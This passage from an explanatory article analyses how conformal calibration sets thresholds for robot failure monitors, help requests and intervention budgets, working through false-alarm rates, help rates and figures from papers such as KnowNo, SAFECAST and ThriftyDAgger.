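The promised false-alarm rate also isn't guaranteed for each object or household separately. Suppose nine dinners in ten involve only plates and the tenth involves mugs. A false-alarm rate of 2 percent with plates and 32 percent with mugs averages 5 percent. A family that owns mostly mugs would see a false stop at nearly one dinner in three, even though the maker had kept its promise. The maker could calibrate a separate threshold for mugs, but it would need enough successful episodes with mugs alone.

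A maker can adapt the procedure to provide other guarantees. For a domain monitor, it should calibrate on all episodes inside the validated domain, including those where the robot failed. To limit misses, it could rank failed episodes by score and set the threshold low enough that 95 percent of them exceed it. This limit, too, covers only new failures that resemble the collected ones. One threshold can satisfy limits on both false alarms and misses only if the score separates successes from failures well enough, and calibration can't improve that separation.

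### How many episodes it takes

With 18 successful episodes and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the corrected position is 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19. There is no 19th episode, so only an infinite threshold guarantees the rate, and the monitor never acts. A 5 percent rate requires at least 19 successful episodes, a 1 percent rate at least 99, and a 0.1 percent rate at least 999.

The ranking argument gives a false-alarm rate of 5 percent only as an average over all the sets of episodes the maker might have collected. Some sets contain an unusually clumsy success that pushes the threshold up, while others contain only smooth runs and leave it too low. The maker sets one threshold from one set, so the robots it sells may have a false-alarm rate above or below 5 percent.

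With 19 episodes, the threshold is the highest score among them. If all 19 scores fall below the threshold that would give a 10 percent false-alarm rate, the maker ends up with a rate above 10 percent, more than twice the 5 percent it chose. The chance of this is 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5 percent. With 99 episodes, it falls to about 2.5 percent, but the chance of a rate above 5 percent is still 44 percent, because the procedure aims for 5 percent on average.

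A maker that wants confidence in its particular threshold must aim for a lower false-alarm rate. If it still uses the highest score as the threshold, it needs 59 episodes to be 95 percent confident that the rate is no more than 5 percent, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. With 99 episodes, it can get the same confidence by using the second-highest score instead of the fifth-highest. Both changes raise the threshold, so the monitor will catch fewer failures.

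| Chosen false-alarm rate | Successful episodes for a finite threshold | Successful episodes for 95% confidence in the threshold actually set | False stops in 200 normal episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 10 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 0.2 |

The last column shows why a maker might want the stricter rates. If the fleet clears 200 tables a day, all of them normal, cutting false stops from ten a day to one every five days takes at least 999 successful episodes. At two minutes each, including laying the table again, that is about 33 hours of robot time. The 95 percent confidence version takes about 100 hours.

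The episodes must also vary as much as the ones the robot will meet. A thousand dinners in one test kitchen may give an excellent estimate of the false-alarm rate there but a poor estimate of the rate in other kitchens.

Researchers usually calibrate with far fewer runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues set aside 60 successful demonstrations across six simulated tasks to calibrate their progress monitor. Demonstrations also differ slightly from the policy's own runs, which may be slower or less steady even when they succeed. Ma and colleagues had 60 episodes per policy available for calibration and used only the successful ones, which leaves about 32 to 49 at the policies' average success rates.

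The smallest calibration sets are in *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026), which studied how this kind of monitor behaves when conditions change. The set for one policy on a real robot contained 14 successful episodes from the original conditions. The lowest false-alarm rate that 14 episodes can support is 1 in 15, or 6.7 percent. Yet the paper reports results at the 2 and 5 percent levels, where the monitor did raise alarms, so the exact guarantee can't have applied to those settings, even before conditions changed.

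### Four monitors and their tests

The four monitors below all use conformal prediction to set their thresholds, but they were tested on different policies and tasks. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 are related general-purpose policies from the company Physical Intelligence, and X-VLA is a smaller general-purpose policy. LIBERO-10 is a set of ten long simulated tasks. LIBERO-Plus changes the conditions of tasks from the same family.

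| Monitor | Policies | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST | 500 per policy on LIBERO-10, 800 on eight other simulated tasks and 780 on 13 real ones |
| *VLA-FAIL* | π0.5, X-VLA | About 80 on each of six real tasks, plus LIBERO-Plus |
| *SAFECAST* | OpenVLA and π0 in simulation, π0 and π0-FAST on a real arm | 2,406 test episodes per policy on LIBERO-Plus, plus real pick-and-place tasks |
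| *FailureSpot* | OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST | 500 per policy on LIBERO-10 |

*SAFE* calibrated its band on tasks the detector had seen and tested it on tasks it hadn't. A household would also use a general-purpose robot on new tasks, but doing so breaks the assumption behind the guarantee. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen rate in two of five sets of tests and exceeded it in the other three. None of the older detectors the paper tested kept to the chosen rate across all five. The paper attributes this to the new tasks' scores following a different distribution, and it still considers conformal prediction a principled way to choose a threshold.

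The score also got worse on new tasks. On the real robot arm, the area under the curve for the better of the two detectors fell from 0.87 on familiar tasks to 0.64 on new ones. In simulation the drop was smaller, from 0.81 to 0.78 on average. A maker that relied on the simulated results would overestimate how well the monitor works in a real kitchen.

At a 15 percent level, the same detector flagged 40 percent of π0-FAST's simulated failures after the first step. *SAFE* treats this as forecasting failures well in advance. But very little has happened after one step, so the detector may be recognizing starting positions or tasks that the policy tends to fail at. That would still be useful for deciding whether to begin a task, but less so for telling which of two similar attempts is going wrong.

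Ma and colleagues made the test harder by training and calibrating on only three tasks and testing on the other seven. On the new tasks, their best detector reached areas under the curve of 0.82 for π0 and 0.83 for π0-FAST, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the comparable detector from *SAFE*. With OpenVLA, neither detector did much better than guessing. They also marked when each run first went wrong, including runs that recovered and succeeded. Calibration counts these recovered runs as successes, so their high scores raise the threshold and make the monitor slower to react to later fumbles.

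They tried 15 levels between 2 and 90 percent. At the level with the highest balanced accuracy, which averages the detection rate and the rate of correctly staying silent, their alarms came on average before the failure began. A maker needs labeled failures from the new tasks to identify that level, and with those it can also estimate the detection rate directly and choose its threshold by cost.

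### When conditions change

A modest change in conditions can raise the false-alarm rate well above the promised one. Suppose the scores of successful episodes follow a bell curve and the maker sets the threshold to give 5 percent false alarms. A new tablecloth then raises every score but doesn't affect how well the robot clears tables. With the same threshold, the false-alarm rate becomes 13 percent if scores rise by half a standard deviation and 26 percent if they rise by a full one.

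Rajaprakash and colleagues measured a shift of this kind by training and calibrating a detector like the one in *SAFE* on ordinary simulated scenes, then testing it on LIBERO-Plus. They don't give false-alarm rates, but report the F1 score, which combines alarm precision and detection rate into one number up to 1. Readers can still estimate the false-alarm rates for π0, because the detectors caught nearly all of its failures at every level.

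π0 failed in 860 of its 2,406 test episodes and succeeded in 1,546. At a 5 percent level, the detector calibrated in ordinary conditions had an F1 of 0.845. If it caught all 860 failures, this implies a precision of 73 percent, so it also raised about 315 false alarms. That is 20 percent of the successful episodes, four times the promised rate. If it caught only 95 percent of failures, the estimate would be 17 percent.

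Their remedy is to collect extra episodes in deliberately altered conditions. In simulation, they added distracting objects to the scene and reworded the instructions, then ran the policy again. They used these episodes both to train the detector and to calibrate it. The table gives the estimated false-alarm rates with and without the extra episodes, calculated in the same way.

| Promised false-alarm rate | Ordinary episodes only | Altered episodes added |
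|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 27% | 13% |
| 20% | 33% | 20% |

The remedy roughly halved false alarms at the stricter levels, but at the 5 percent level the robot would still stop twice as often as intended. Most of the benefit at that level came from training. Adding the altered episodes only to the training set raised F1 from 0.845 to 0.890, while adding them only to the calibration set lowered it slightly, to 0.841. Adding them to both sets raised it to 0.914.

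On the real robot, the detector for π0 missed most failures. At a 5 percent level, its F1 was only 0.153, which means it caught about 8 or 9 percent of failures if most of its alarms were true. Adding the altered episodes to both the training and calibration sets raised F1 to 0.244, or about 15 percent of failures under the same assumption. Adding them only to the training set worked better, with an F1 of 0.413. This is probably because the altered successes had high scores, so including them in calibration raised the threshold and made the detector miss more failures.

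These results show that a calibrated monitor can still raise too many alarms or too few. In simulation, the π0 detector was too sensitive to the new conditions and would have annoyed its users with false alarms. On the real arm, it rarely raised an alarm even though the policy failed in more than half of the test episodes, so anyone checking only the false-alarm rate would have thought the monitor was working.

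More variety didn't help either. Rajaprakash and colleagues also tried changes in lighting and tabletop texture, and instructions that used the passive voice or contained a negation. Pooling all of these generally gave worse results than using the distracting objects and simple rewordings alone. They acknowledge that performance may still fall in conditions unlike any they collected, and that their method does not restore the formal guarantee.

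A limit on false alarms is useful even if it holds only in familiar conditions, because most dinners are ordinary and needless stops on ordinary evenings are what wear people down. The guarantee doesn't help with misses in new conditions, which is when a robot needs a monitor most. The maker of a domain monitor should want the guarantee to fail in new conditions, with the alarm rate holding on validated objects and rising sharply everywhere else.

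### Joining two detectors with "or"

A maker may want several detectors because each one detects different problems. *VLA-FAIL* raises an alarm if the policy's internal features look unfamiliar or if its successive plans disagree. Seligmann and colleagues found that checking for disagreement between plans worked well for catching jerky, erratic movement, while checking for unfamiliar features worked better for catching a robot that kept retrying the same action.

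Each detector's threshold was calibrated separately, so their false alarms add up. If two detectors each have a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the combined rate is between 5 and 10 percent. It is 5 percent if both always raise false alarms in the same episodes, 10 percent if they never do, and 9.75 percent if they are independent. Over 200 normal episodes a day, the robot could make up to 20 false stops instead of 10. The combined rate rises with more detectors, and ten independent ones at 5 percent each would raise at least one false alarm in about 40 percent of normal episodes.

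Seligmann and colleagues' results suggest that this reduces precision in practice. They summarize each detector by the area under a curve of alarm precision against detection rate, where 1 is perfect. With X-VLA on LIBERO-Plus, disagreement between plans alone averaged 0.96, unfamiliar features alone 0.87, and the combination 0.94. With π0.5, the figures were 0.75, 0.64 and 0.72. The combination scored slightly lower than the better detector alone in both cases. In one real kitchen task with π0.5, it scored much lower, at 0.74 against 0.99.

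The combination had other advantages. With X-VLA in simulation, it warned earlier than either detector alone at a given precision. It was also more dependable, ranking among the three best of six methods on nearly all tasks. A maker that can't predict how its robot will fail might reasonably accept a few more false alarms in exchange for these advantages. Neither detector detects when a robot calmly does the wrong thing, such as ignoring the instruction, so the combination doesn't either. Seligmann and colleagues state that the method gives no formal safety guarantee and that nobody should rely on it alone around people.

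The maker can keep the combined rate at 5 percent in two simple ways. It can calibrate each detector at 2.5 percent, which is safe however much their alarms overlap but takes at least 39 successful episodes instead of 19. Or it can merge the scores into one before calibrating, for example by putting both on a common scale and taking the higher. The pair then counts as a single monitor, so 19 episodes are enough. Merging is usually better, because separate calibration leaves part of the 5 percent unused when both detectors raise false alarms on the same episodes.

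### Thresholds that adapt during deployment

If the tablecloth has changed the scores, the maker could keep adjusting the threshold, raising it by 0.019 after every false alarm and lowering it by 0.001 after every successful episode without one. The threshold can't keep rising or falling forever, because alarms stop when it is too high and become constant when it is too low. Its rises and falls must therefore balance in the long run. One rise cancels 19 falls, so one successful episode in 20, or 5 percent, has a false alarm. This holds even if conditions keep changing, so the rule doesn't need exchangeability.

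In return, the maker gives up any guarantee about a particular episode. The false-alarm rate matches the chosen one only over a long period, and false alarms can come in bursts. If a new kitchen requires a threshold 0.2 higher, the robot will raise at least 11 false alarms before the threshold is high enough. Larger steps would get there sooner but make the threshold fluctuate more in normal use. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* showed that learning during deployment doesn't prevent bursts either.

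The rule also holds the false-alarm rate at 5 percent when it could be lower, which turns the limit the maker set to protect its customers into a target. In a quiet household where the robot never does anything that warrants an alarm, the rule lowers the threshold until false alarms begin. The maker can prevent this by setting a minimum threshold.

Finding out which alarms were false is harder. To check a failure monitor's alarms, its maker would have to let some episodes continue after an alarm, which is acceptable with plastic cups but not with a pan of hot oil. A domain monitor's alarms, by contrast, are easy to check.

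The most serious risk is that the threshold rises as the task becomes more dangerous. Suppose a household gradually fills its table with fragile glasses, and the robot clears them successfully but with less and less margin. Each success with a high score counts as a false alarm and raises the threshold. By the time the robot is close to breaking something, the threshold is too high for such scores to trigger an alarm. The maker can prevent this by capping the threshold, but whenever the threshold reaches the cap, the false-alarm rate can again rise above 5 percent.

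## Target success rates and the help rates they produce

Calibration can also determine when a robot asks a question. Ren and colleagues introduced this use in 2023 with KnowNo, the system whose robot asks which bowl belongs in the microwave. The user chooses a success rate, such as 85 percent of tasks, and calibration finds a threshold at which the robot reaches that rate with a person's help. The user does not set the help rate, which depends on the target, the ambiguity of the instructions and the quality of the language model.

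Planners before KnowNo scored possible actions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes one, SayCan, which preferred skills that were both relevant to the instruction and likely to succeed in the robot's current situation. KnowNo added a statistical rule for when to ask for help.

### A question whenever more than one option remains

KnowNo turns planning into a multiple-choice test. Suppose the table-clearing robot sees two mugs and the user says "put my mug away". The system takes four steps:

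1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The system adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives its confidence in each letter.
3. The system keeps every option whose confidence reaches the threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, a person picks the right one, describes the missing action if the answer is E, or halts the robot if the right option isn't on the list.

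A model's probability for a whole sentence depends heavily on the sentence's length, so a long correct plan can score below a short wrong one. Using letters avoids this problem because the model chooses a letter in a single step, whatever the plan's length.

Ren and colleagues collected 400 tasks and labelled the right option in each, which took about an hour and a half for one-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. They then used conformal prediction to set the threshold low enough to keep the right option on the list at the chosen rate. They wanted 99 percent confidence that the particular threshold they set would meet the target, so for an 85 percent target they aimed for about 89 percent.

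Suppose the model's confidence is 0.50 for the blue mug, 0.38 for the red mug, 0.07 for a plate and 0.05 for the other two options together. The table shows what happens at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Options kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Blue mug | Puts the blue mug away |
| 0.20 | Blue mug, red mug | Asks which mug |
| 0.06 | Blue mug, red mug, plate | Asks, and offers the plate as well |

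A higher success target requires a lower threshold, so the robot keeps more options and asks more questions. The guarantee does not limit how often the robot asks, so a robot that asks about every plate can still satisfy it.

In a task with several steps, one wrong step can spoil the result. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on the lowest confidence the model gave to the right option at any step of an episode, so the resulting threshold covers the whole episode.

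The guarantee assumes that new tasks resemble the calibration tasks, that the scene description is right, that the robot can carry out whatever step it chooses, and that the person answers correctly. The third assumption failed in a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen. With an 85 percent target, the robot had the right plan in 87 percent of tasks but completed only 76 percent, so a user would have seen a success rate below the target even though the planning met it.

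### What a 75 percent target cost in questions

Ren and colleagues also had a robot arm sort three toy food items according to a simulated person's tastes. The person liked eggs and fruit and disliked donuts and sweets, but the robot's instructions gave only some of these preferences, so the robot often could not know where an item should go. The target success rate was 75 percent.

One experiment compared KnowNo with Simple Set, an uncalibrated method that adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence passes a chosen threshold. The threshold was tuned so that both methods planned equally well, and each then ran for 50 episodes.

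| | KnowNo | Simple Set | Never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a correct plan | 76% | 76% | 41% |
| Episodes completed | 74% | 72% | 38% |
| Steps with a help request | 58% | 72% | 0% |
| Episodes with a help request | 92% | 100% | 0% |

Calibration removed about a fifth of the questions without making the plans worse, but the robot still needed human help in more than nine out of ten episodes.

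The help rate per step measures how much work the helper has, while the rate per episode, which is much less encouraging, indicates whether the user can leave the room. If each episode has three steps and each step has an independent 58 percent chance of a question, the chance of at least one question is 1 − 0.42³, or 93 percent, which is close to the observed rate.

KnowNo also asked for help in many more episodes than the minimum needed for these gains. Help can raise the success rate only in episodes that the robot would otherwise have got wrong, so going from 41 to 76 percent takes help in at least 35 percent of episodes. KnowNo asked in 92 percent. In the office kitchen, the robot planned correctly in 62 percent of tasks without help and 87 percent with it, so the minimum help rate was 25 percent. The actual rate was 67 percent.

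A robot could reach the minimum only if it knew which of its guesses were wrong. Many of the extra questions were also reasonable. If a robot can't tell whose mug is whose, it should ask, even when its guess would have been right by chance.

### Weaker models ask more

The guarantee holds with any language model because calibration compensates for a weak model by making the robot ask for help more often. A weak model sometimes assigns very little confidence to the right option. Keeping that option on the list in 85 percent of tasks then requires a low threshold, which lets in wrong options too. If a model gave every option the same confidence, the system would keep them all. The robot would still meet its target, but the person would make every decision.

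The guaranteed success rate covers the robot and the person working together, so a buyer also needs the help rate to know how much of the work the robot does.

In the kitchen tasks, KnowNo asked for help in 67 percent of cases with Google's PaLM 2 model and in 86 percent with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. With both models, 87 percent of plans were correct. GPT-3.5 tended to favour options D and E over A and B, and calibration compensated for that bias with more help requests.

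Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, found the same pattern with simulated teams of household robots. The table gives the share of individual decisions for which the robots needed a person's help.

| Language model | 90% success target | 95% success target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9% | 15.6% |
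| Llama 2 7B | 25% | 40% |

These rates aren't comparable with KnowNo's, although they look far better. Requests such as "deliver a tomato and an apple to the sink" are less ambiguous than requests that depend on a stranger's taste in food. The rates are also per decision, and a team makes many decisions in one mission. If a mission takes 30 decisions and the questions are independent, a 4.4 percent rate means that about 74 percent of missions include at least one question.

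The help rate also depends on how many options the planner has. Each robot chose among 28 actions, so a planner choosing for two robots at once faced 784 combinations. With Llama 2 and a 90 percent target, Wang and colleagues measured a help rate of 88 percent when the model chose for both robots together and 29 percent when it chose for one at a time. A robot maker can therefore reduce help requests by splitting a decision into smaller ones, without buying a better model.

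Improving the prediction model can greatly reduce the help a robot needs to reach about the same success rate. Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, simulated a robot car that had to predict which of five narrow hallways a human driver would take. With a predictor that succeeded in 59 percent of episodes unaided, the car had a help rate of 27 percent and a success rate of 86 percent. With a predictor that succeeded in 68 percent unaided, the help rate was 4 percent and the success rate was 87 percent.

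A maker can also train a model to ask for help less often. The calibrated threshold depends mostly on the tasks in which the model has the least confidence in the right option, so extra confidence on easy tasks does little to reduce questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) introduces a training method that accounts for the later conformal step and aims to minimize the share of time steps that need help. It reports substantially lower help rates than both ordinary training and an earlier method of this kind. The maker still has to calibrate the model before deployment, and should do so with examples kept out of training.

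The figures for KnowNo and the robot teams come from language models dating from 2024 or earlier, so they are best treated as historical. A current model would probably plan correctly more often without help, which would lower the minimum number of questions. But even a perfect model can't tell which of two identical mugs belongs to the speaker unless something in the scene or the conversation shows it.

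### Over-asking and overstepping

A help rate combines questions that the robot should ask with questions that it shouldn't. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, separate them with two measures:

over-ask rate = unambiguous tasks in which the robot is uncertain / all unambiguous tasks

overstep rate = tasks in which the robot is certain but wrong / all tasks in which the robot is certain

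A robot over-asks when it requests help with an unambiguous task, such as asking which mug to put away when there is only one. It oversteps when it acts confidently on a wrong choice, such as putting away the wrong mug when there are two, without asking.

A robot should ask for help whenever an instruction is ambiguous, so the ideal help rate is the share of instructions that are ambiguous. A low help rate therefore isn't necessarily good, and even a robot that matches the ideal rate can ask at the wrong times. One test by Liang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo on 200 household tasks. The published percentages imply that 137 of the tasks were ambiguous, which makes the ideal help rate 68.5 percent.

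| | Help rate per task | Needless questions | Ambiguous tasks without a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal robot | 68.5% | 0 | 0 |
| KnowNo | 72.0% | 30 | 23 |
| Introspective planning, calibrated | 60.5% | 2 | 18 |

KnowNo made the wrong decision about whether to ask for help in 53 tasks, while the new method did so in 20. KnowNo's help rate was still closer to the ideal, 3.5 points away compared with 8 for the new method, because its needless requests nearly cancelled out the times it should have asked but didn't.

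A robot can also ask the wrong question when it is right to ask for help. Liang and colleagues describe a user who wants "the soda" and a robot that offers Coke, Sprite and an apple. KnowNo's original measures count this as a success because the list includes the drink the user wanted, but the apple would probably make the user doubt that the robot understood the request.

The over-ask rate matters more in a home than in these tests, where researchers deliberately included many ambiguous instructions. When Liang and colleagues gave KnowNo only unambiguous instructions, it asked for help in 36.5 percent of tasks with GPT-4 Turbo and 67 percent with GPT-3.5. Suppose 5 percent of a family's instructions are ambiguous, and the robot asks about 85.5 percent of those, as KnowNo did when all the instructions were ambiguous. With GPT-4 Turbo, the family would then answer about eight needless questions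 for each useful one. A monitor has the same problem when danger is rare.

### The price of a guarantee

Introspective planning tries to reduce over-asking by having the model reason before it chooses. People label the valid options for 400 example tasks, and the model writes an explanation of why those options are valid. For each new instruction, the system adds the three most similar examples to the prompt. The model can either list the valid options directly or give confidence scores for calibration.

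Liang and colleagues tested both versions on 200 household tasks with added safety hazards, such as a choice between a plastic and a metal tray for the oven. They used GPT-4 Turbo and set the calibrated methods to an 85 percent target.

| | KnowNo | Introspective, calibrated | Introspective, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Help rate per task | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
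| Over-ask rate | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Overstep rate | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Exactly the valid options listed | 37.5% | 58.0% | 93.0% |

The calibrated introspective planner's better reasoning cut over-asking to one in sixteen unambiguous tasks, from about half with KnowNo, the other calibrated method. It improved safety much less than the difference in overstep rates (the share of tasks done without asking that went wrong) would imply. KnowNo acted without asking in 22.5 percent of tasks and was wrong in 35.3 percent of those, or about 8 percent of all tasks. The introspective planner acted without asking in 37 percent of tasks and was wrong in 21.6 percent of those, also about 8 percent of all tasks. Its overstep rate is lower mainly because it acted without asking more often.

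The direct version had no guarantee but did better on every measure except the help rate, which isn't meant to be as low as possible. However, its reported over-ask rate of zero conflicts with the other figures if they all cover the same 200 tasks. Another method in the same test had an over-ask rate of 1.3 percent, which is possible only with at least 75 unambiguous tasks. That leaves at most 125 ambiguous ones, but the direct version asked for help in 135, so at least ten of its questions must have been needless. It probably does ask few needless questions, since its over-ask rate was 3.2 percent in the earlier test, where the figures are consistent.

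Part of the nine-point drop in success with the guarantee comes from the choice of target. The calibrated version was set to succeed 85 percent of the time and did slightly better. A higher target would raise both the success rate and the number of questions the robot asks.

The rest of the gap comes from a real weakness in the calibration method, which assumes that exactly one option is right. When an instruction is ambiguous, several options are valid and the model's confidence is split among them. Liang and colleagues tried a version that allowed several right answers, but it kept too many options and did worse.

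The guarantee is most useful when the model is weak. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 Turbo, KnowNo's success rate stayed at 84.5 percent, but its help rate rose to 94 percent and its over-ask rate to 88.5 percent. The success rate of Auto-CoT, an uncalibrated method, fell from 85.5 to 44 percent, while that of the direct introspective planner fell only to 91 percent. A maker that switches to a cheaper model will therefore get more questions from its robots if it recalibrates, and may get more failed tasks if it relies on uncalibrated answers.

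Ordinary testing can provide a guarantee too. The direct version failed in 7 of 200 tasks. If the researchers didn't tune it on those tasks, they can be 95 percent confident that it succeeds in at least about 93 percent of tasks of the same kind, which is better than the 85 percent that the calibrated methods guarantee. But calibration lets the maker choose the success rate in advance, while a maker who relies on testing has to accept the rate it finds or improve the planner.

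### When the helper is wrong

All these success rates assume that the person who answers is always right. Ren and colleagues suggest that future work add human error to the calibration.

The assumption that people answer correctly matters more as the robot asks for help more often. If a robot requests help in 60 percent of tasks and 10 percent of the answers are wrong, its success rate could fall by up to 6 percentage points, for example from 85 to 79 percent. The loss is smaller if some of those tasks would have failed anyway or if someone notices the mistake in time.

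Wrong answers from people lower the success rate more in tasks with several steps. In the food-sorting test, the robot asked for help at 58 percent of steps. If 10 percent of answers were wrong, about 5.8 percent of steps would go wrong for that reason, and about 16 percent of three-step episodes would contain at least one wrong answer. The share of episodes with a correct plan would fall from 76 to about 64 percent. Wang and colleagues note that their calibration examples contain only correct earlier decisions, so a person's mistake can also put the robots in situations that the calibration never covered.

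Raising the target success rate can lower actual success if the extra help requests add more human errors than the robot errors they prevent. The robots running Llama 2 needed help with 25 percent of decisions at a 90 percent target and 40 percent at a 95 percent target. Suppose a mission takes ten decisions and people answer wrongly 10 percent of the time. If nobody corrects the mistakes and they occur independently, actual success is about 0.90 × 0.975¹⁰, or 70 percent, at the lower target and 0.95 × 0.96¹⁰, or 63 percent, at the higher one.

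A wrong answer of this kind has led a self-driving car to pass a stopped school bus. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for the bus and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

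According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), Waymo had recalled its vehicles in December, after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes of school buses that school year. In the January case, though, the car stopped and sent an appropriate help request. A stricter threshold would have made no difference, because the error came after that request.

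One incident can't show how often remote helpers are wrong, but it is enough reason for a maker not to assume their error rate is zero, even on yes-or-no questions.

A robot could treat a remote agent's answer as evidence rather than as an order. Suppose a car's cameras suggest a 70 percent chance that a school bus has its signals on, and remote agents answer such questions correctly 90 percent of the time. If an agent says the signals are off, the odds that they are on fall from 7:3 to 7:27. That is still a chance of about 21 percent, which is far too high for driving past a school bus, so the car should wait or ask somebody else.

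If a second agent independently said "No", the chance would fall to about 3 percent. But two people looking at the same blurry picture may make the same mistake, so the second answer would usually lower the chance by less. Double-checking also doubles the number of questions, so it makes sense only for answers that could lead to serious harm.

### Limiting mistakes and questions together

KnowNo lets the user choose a success rate, which then determines the help rate. Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning, a method from Lidard and colleagues, lets the user set limits on both. The robot predicts what the person might want, then works out the best action for each possibility. It asks for help only if those actions differ. Suppose the table-clearing robot can't tell whether the user wants a mug washed or just out of the way. If the mug goes into the dishwasher in both cases, the robot doesn't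 need to ask.

The method adjusts the threshold and a second setting called temperature, which spreads the model's confidence more evenly across the options or concentrates it on the most likely one. Lidard and colleagues tried 2,000 thresholds and five temperatures on 400 calibration scenarios. For each combination, they measured how often the right action was missing from the list and how often the robot would ask for help. A combination is acceptable only if statistical tests indicate, with 99 percent confidence overall, that both rates stay within their limits.

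Sometimes no combination passes because the minimum help rate exceeds the user's limit. The kitchen robot planned correctly in 62 percent of tasks without help, so asking questions in 20 percent of tasks could raise its success rate to 82 percent at most. A user who wants 87 percent success and at most 20 percent help can't have both with that model, whatever the threshold. Learning this during calibration is useful because the maker can still improve the model or relax one of the limits.

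In tasks with several steps, the help limit also has to allow for the robot's mistakes. A wrong action can put the robot in situations unlike the calibration scenarios, and it may then ask for help much more often. Lidard and colleagues therefore subtract the permitted rate of missing the right action from the permitted help rate. If a user accepts mistakes in 15 percent of episodes and wants help requests in at most 30 percent, the maker has to calibrate for a help rate of 15 percent.

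The reduction in help requests varied a lot between tests. In the simulated hallways, the help rate was 27 percent, compared with 58 percent for KnowNo at almost the same success rate. With real robot arms and a 75 percent target success rate, the reduction was much smaller. The help rate per episode fell from 98 to 87 percent when one arm sorted household objects into bins, and from 93 to 85 percent in a similar task with two arms.

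In a simulated home where a robot helped a person collect objects, the new method succeeded in 86 percent of episodes with a help rate that rounded to zero. A robot that never asked for help succeeded in 61 percent. The robot using the new method asked too few questions to account for the 25-point gain, so the new settings presumably changed its actions as well.

The weaker results with real arms are probably closer to what a maker should expect when instructions are truly ambiguous. In the two-arm task, the robot planned correctly without help in 40 percent of cases, so it had to ask for help in at least 35 percent to reach its target success rate. A limit on the help rate can remove questions above that minimum, but only a better predictor or clearer instructions can lower the minimum.

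## Intervention budgets and asking only when help is worth its cost

An intervention budget is a limit, set in advance, on how often or how long a robot may call on people. Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning uses one kind, a limit on help requests. Unlike a success target, a budget is based on how much help people can give. A maker can also assign a penalty to each request and let the robot ask whenever the benefit of help exceeds the penalty. Budgets and penalties can lead to the same number of requests on an ordinary day but very different numbers on a day when many things go wrong.

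### Requests, minutes and share of time

A budget can limit the number of requests, the minutes people spend on them, or the share of the robots' running time during which a person is in control. Suppose a fleet of table-clearing robots runs 200 one-minute episodes a day and makes 10 help requests, each taking an operator one minute. The operator then works 10 minutes a day, or 5 percent of the robots' running time.

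If the problems get harder and each request takes six minutes, the fleet still makes 10 requests, but the operator spends an hour on them. A limit of 10 minutes a day would prevent this, but it would allow 60 ten-second requests, which would interrupt the operator every eight minutes on average over an eight-hour shift. A limit on the share of time lets a single operator's workload grow with the fleet. At 5 percent, this fleet could take up 10 minutes of the operator's day, and one ten times as large could take up 100.

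### Switches and their cost

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, describe a robot that learns from the moments when a person takes over, and that decides for itself when to request this help. They define the burden on the person in one episode as:

burden = C × (L + I)

C is the expected number of switches from robot to human control, L is the delay of a switch in both directions, and I is the length of the intervention. Time is measured in timesteps, and the robot or the person takes one action in each.

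Each intervention adds a switching delay, so splitting the same work into shorter interventions takes more of the operator's time. If an operator needs 20 seconds to take over and return to other work, two 10-second interventions take 2 × (20 + 10) = 60 seconds, while one 20-second intervention takes 40.

ThriftyDAgger limits only C, the number of times the human has to switch to helping the robot. The user chooses the share of timesteps at which the robot may request help, such as 1 percent, and the method sets its thresholds to match. Hoque and colleagues argue that this limits the burden on the human as long as switching to the robot takes much longer than helping it.

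The robot requests help if either of two tests exceeds its threshold:

- **Novelty.** Five versions of the policy, each trained on a different sample of the person's demonstrations, propose a movement. The more their proposals differ, the less familiar the situation.
- **Risk.** Another network estimates the chance that the robot will reach its goal, giving slightly less credit to later success. Risk is one minus this estimate.

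The risk test is meant for situations that are familiar but difficult, such as fitting a ring over a peg. The method sets its thresholds by ranking the scores from every state the robot has visited. With a 1 percent budget and 10,000 recorded steps, each threshold is about the 100th highest score. The method recomputes both thresholds after every episode.

Handing control back to the robot takes stronger evidence than requesting help. The robot's proposed action must be close to what the person is doing, and the risk must be below its median. This makes interventions longer, so the person switches less often.

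### Two tests and one budget

Each test can use the full 1 percent, so together they can trigger requests at up to 2 percent of steps. False alarms add up the same way when a maker combines two detectors so that either one can raise the alarm.

In a simulated task with a ring and a peg, Hoque and colleagues measured request rates of 1.15 percent from novelty and 0.79 percent from risk. They describe both as approximately within the 1 percent budget, but together the rates add up to 1.94 percent. Their training totals suggest a smaller overrun, with 84 requests in 5,847 steps of robot control, or 1.4 percent. Requests from novelty alone could exceed their limit because the thresholds were based on past states and the robot kept reaching new ones.

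A maker could give each test 0.5 percent, which keeps the total within budget if new states resemble old ones. This would be better than dropping a test, since the trained robot succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts with both tests, but in only 49 when the researchers removed either one.

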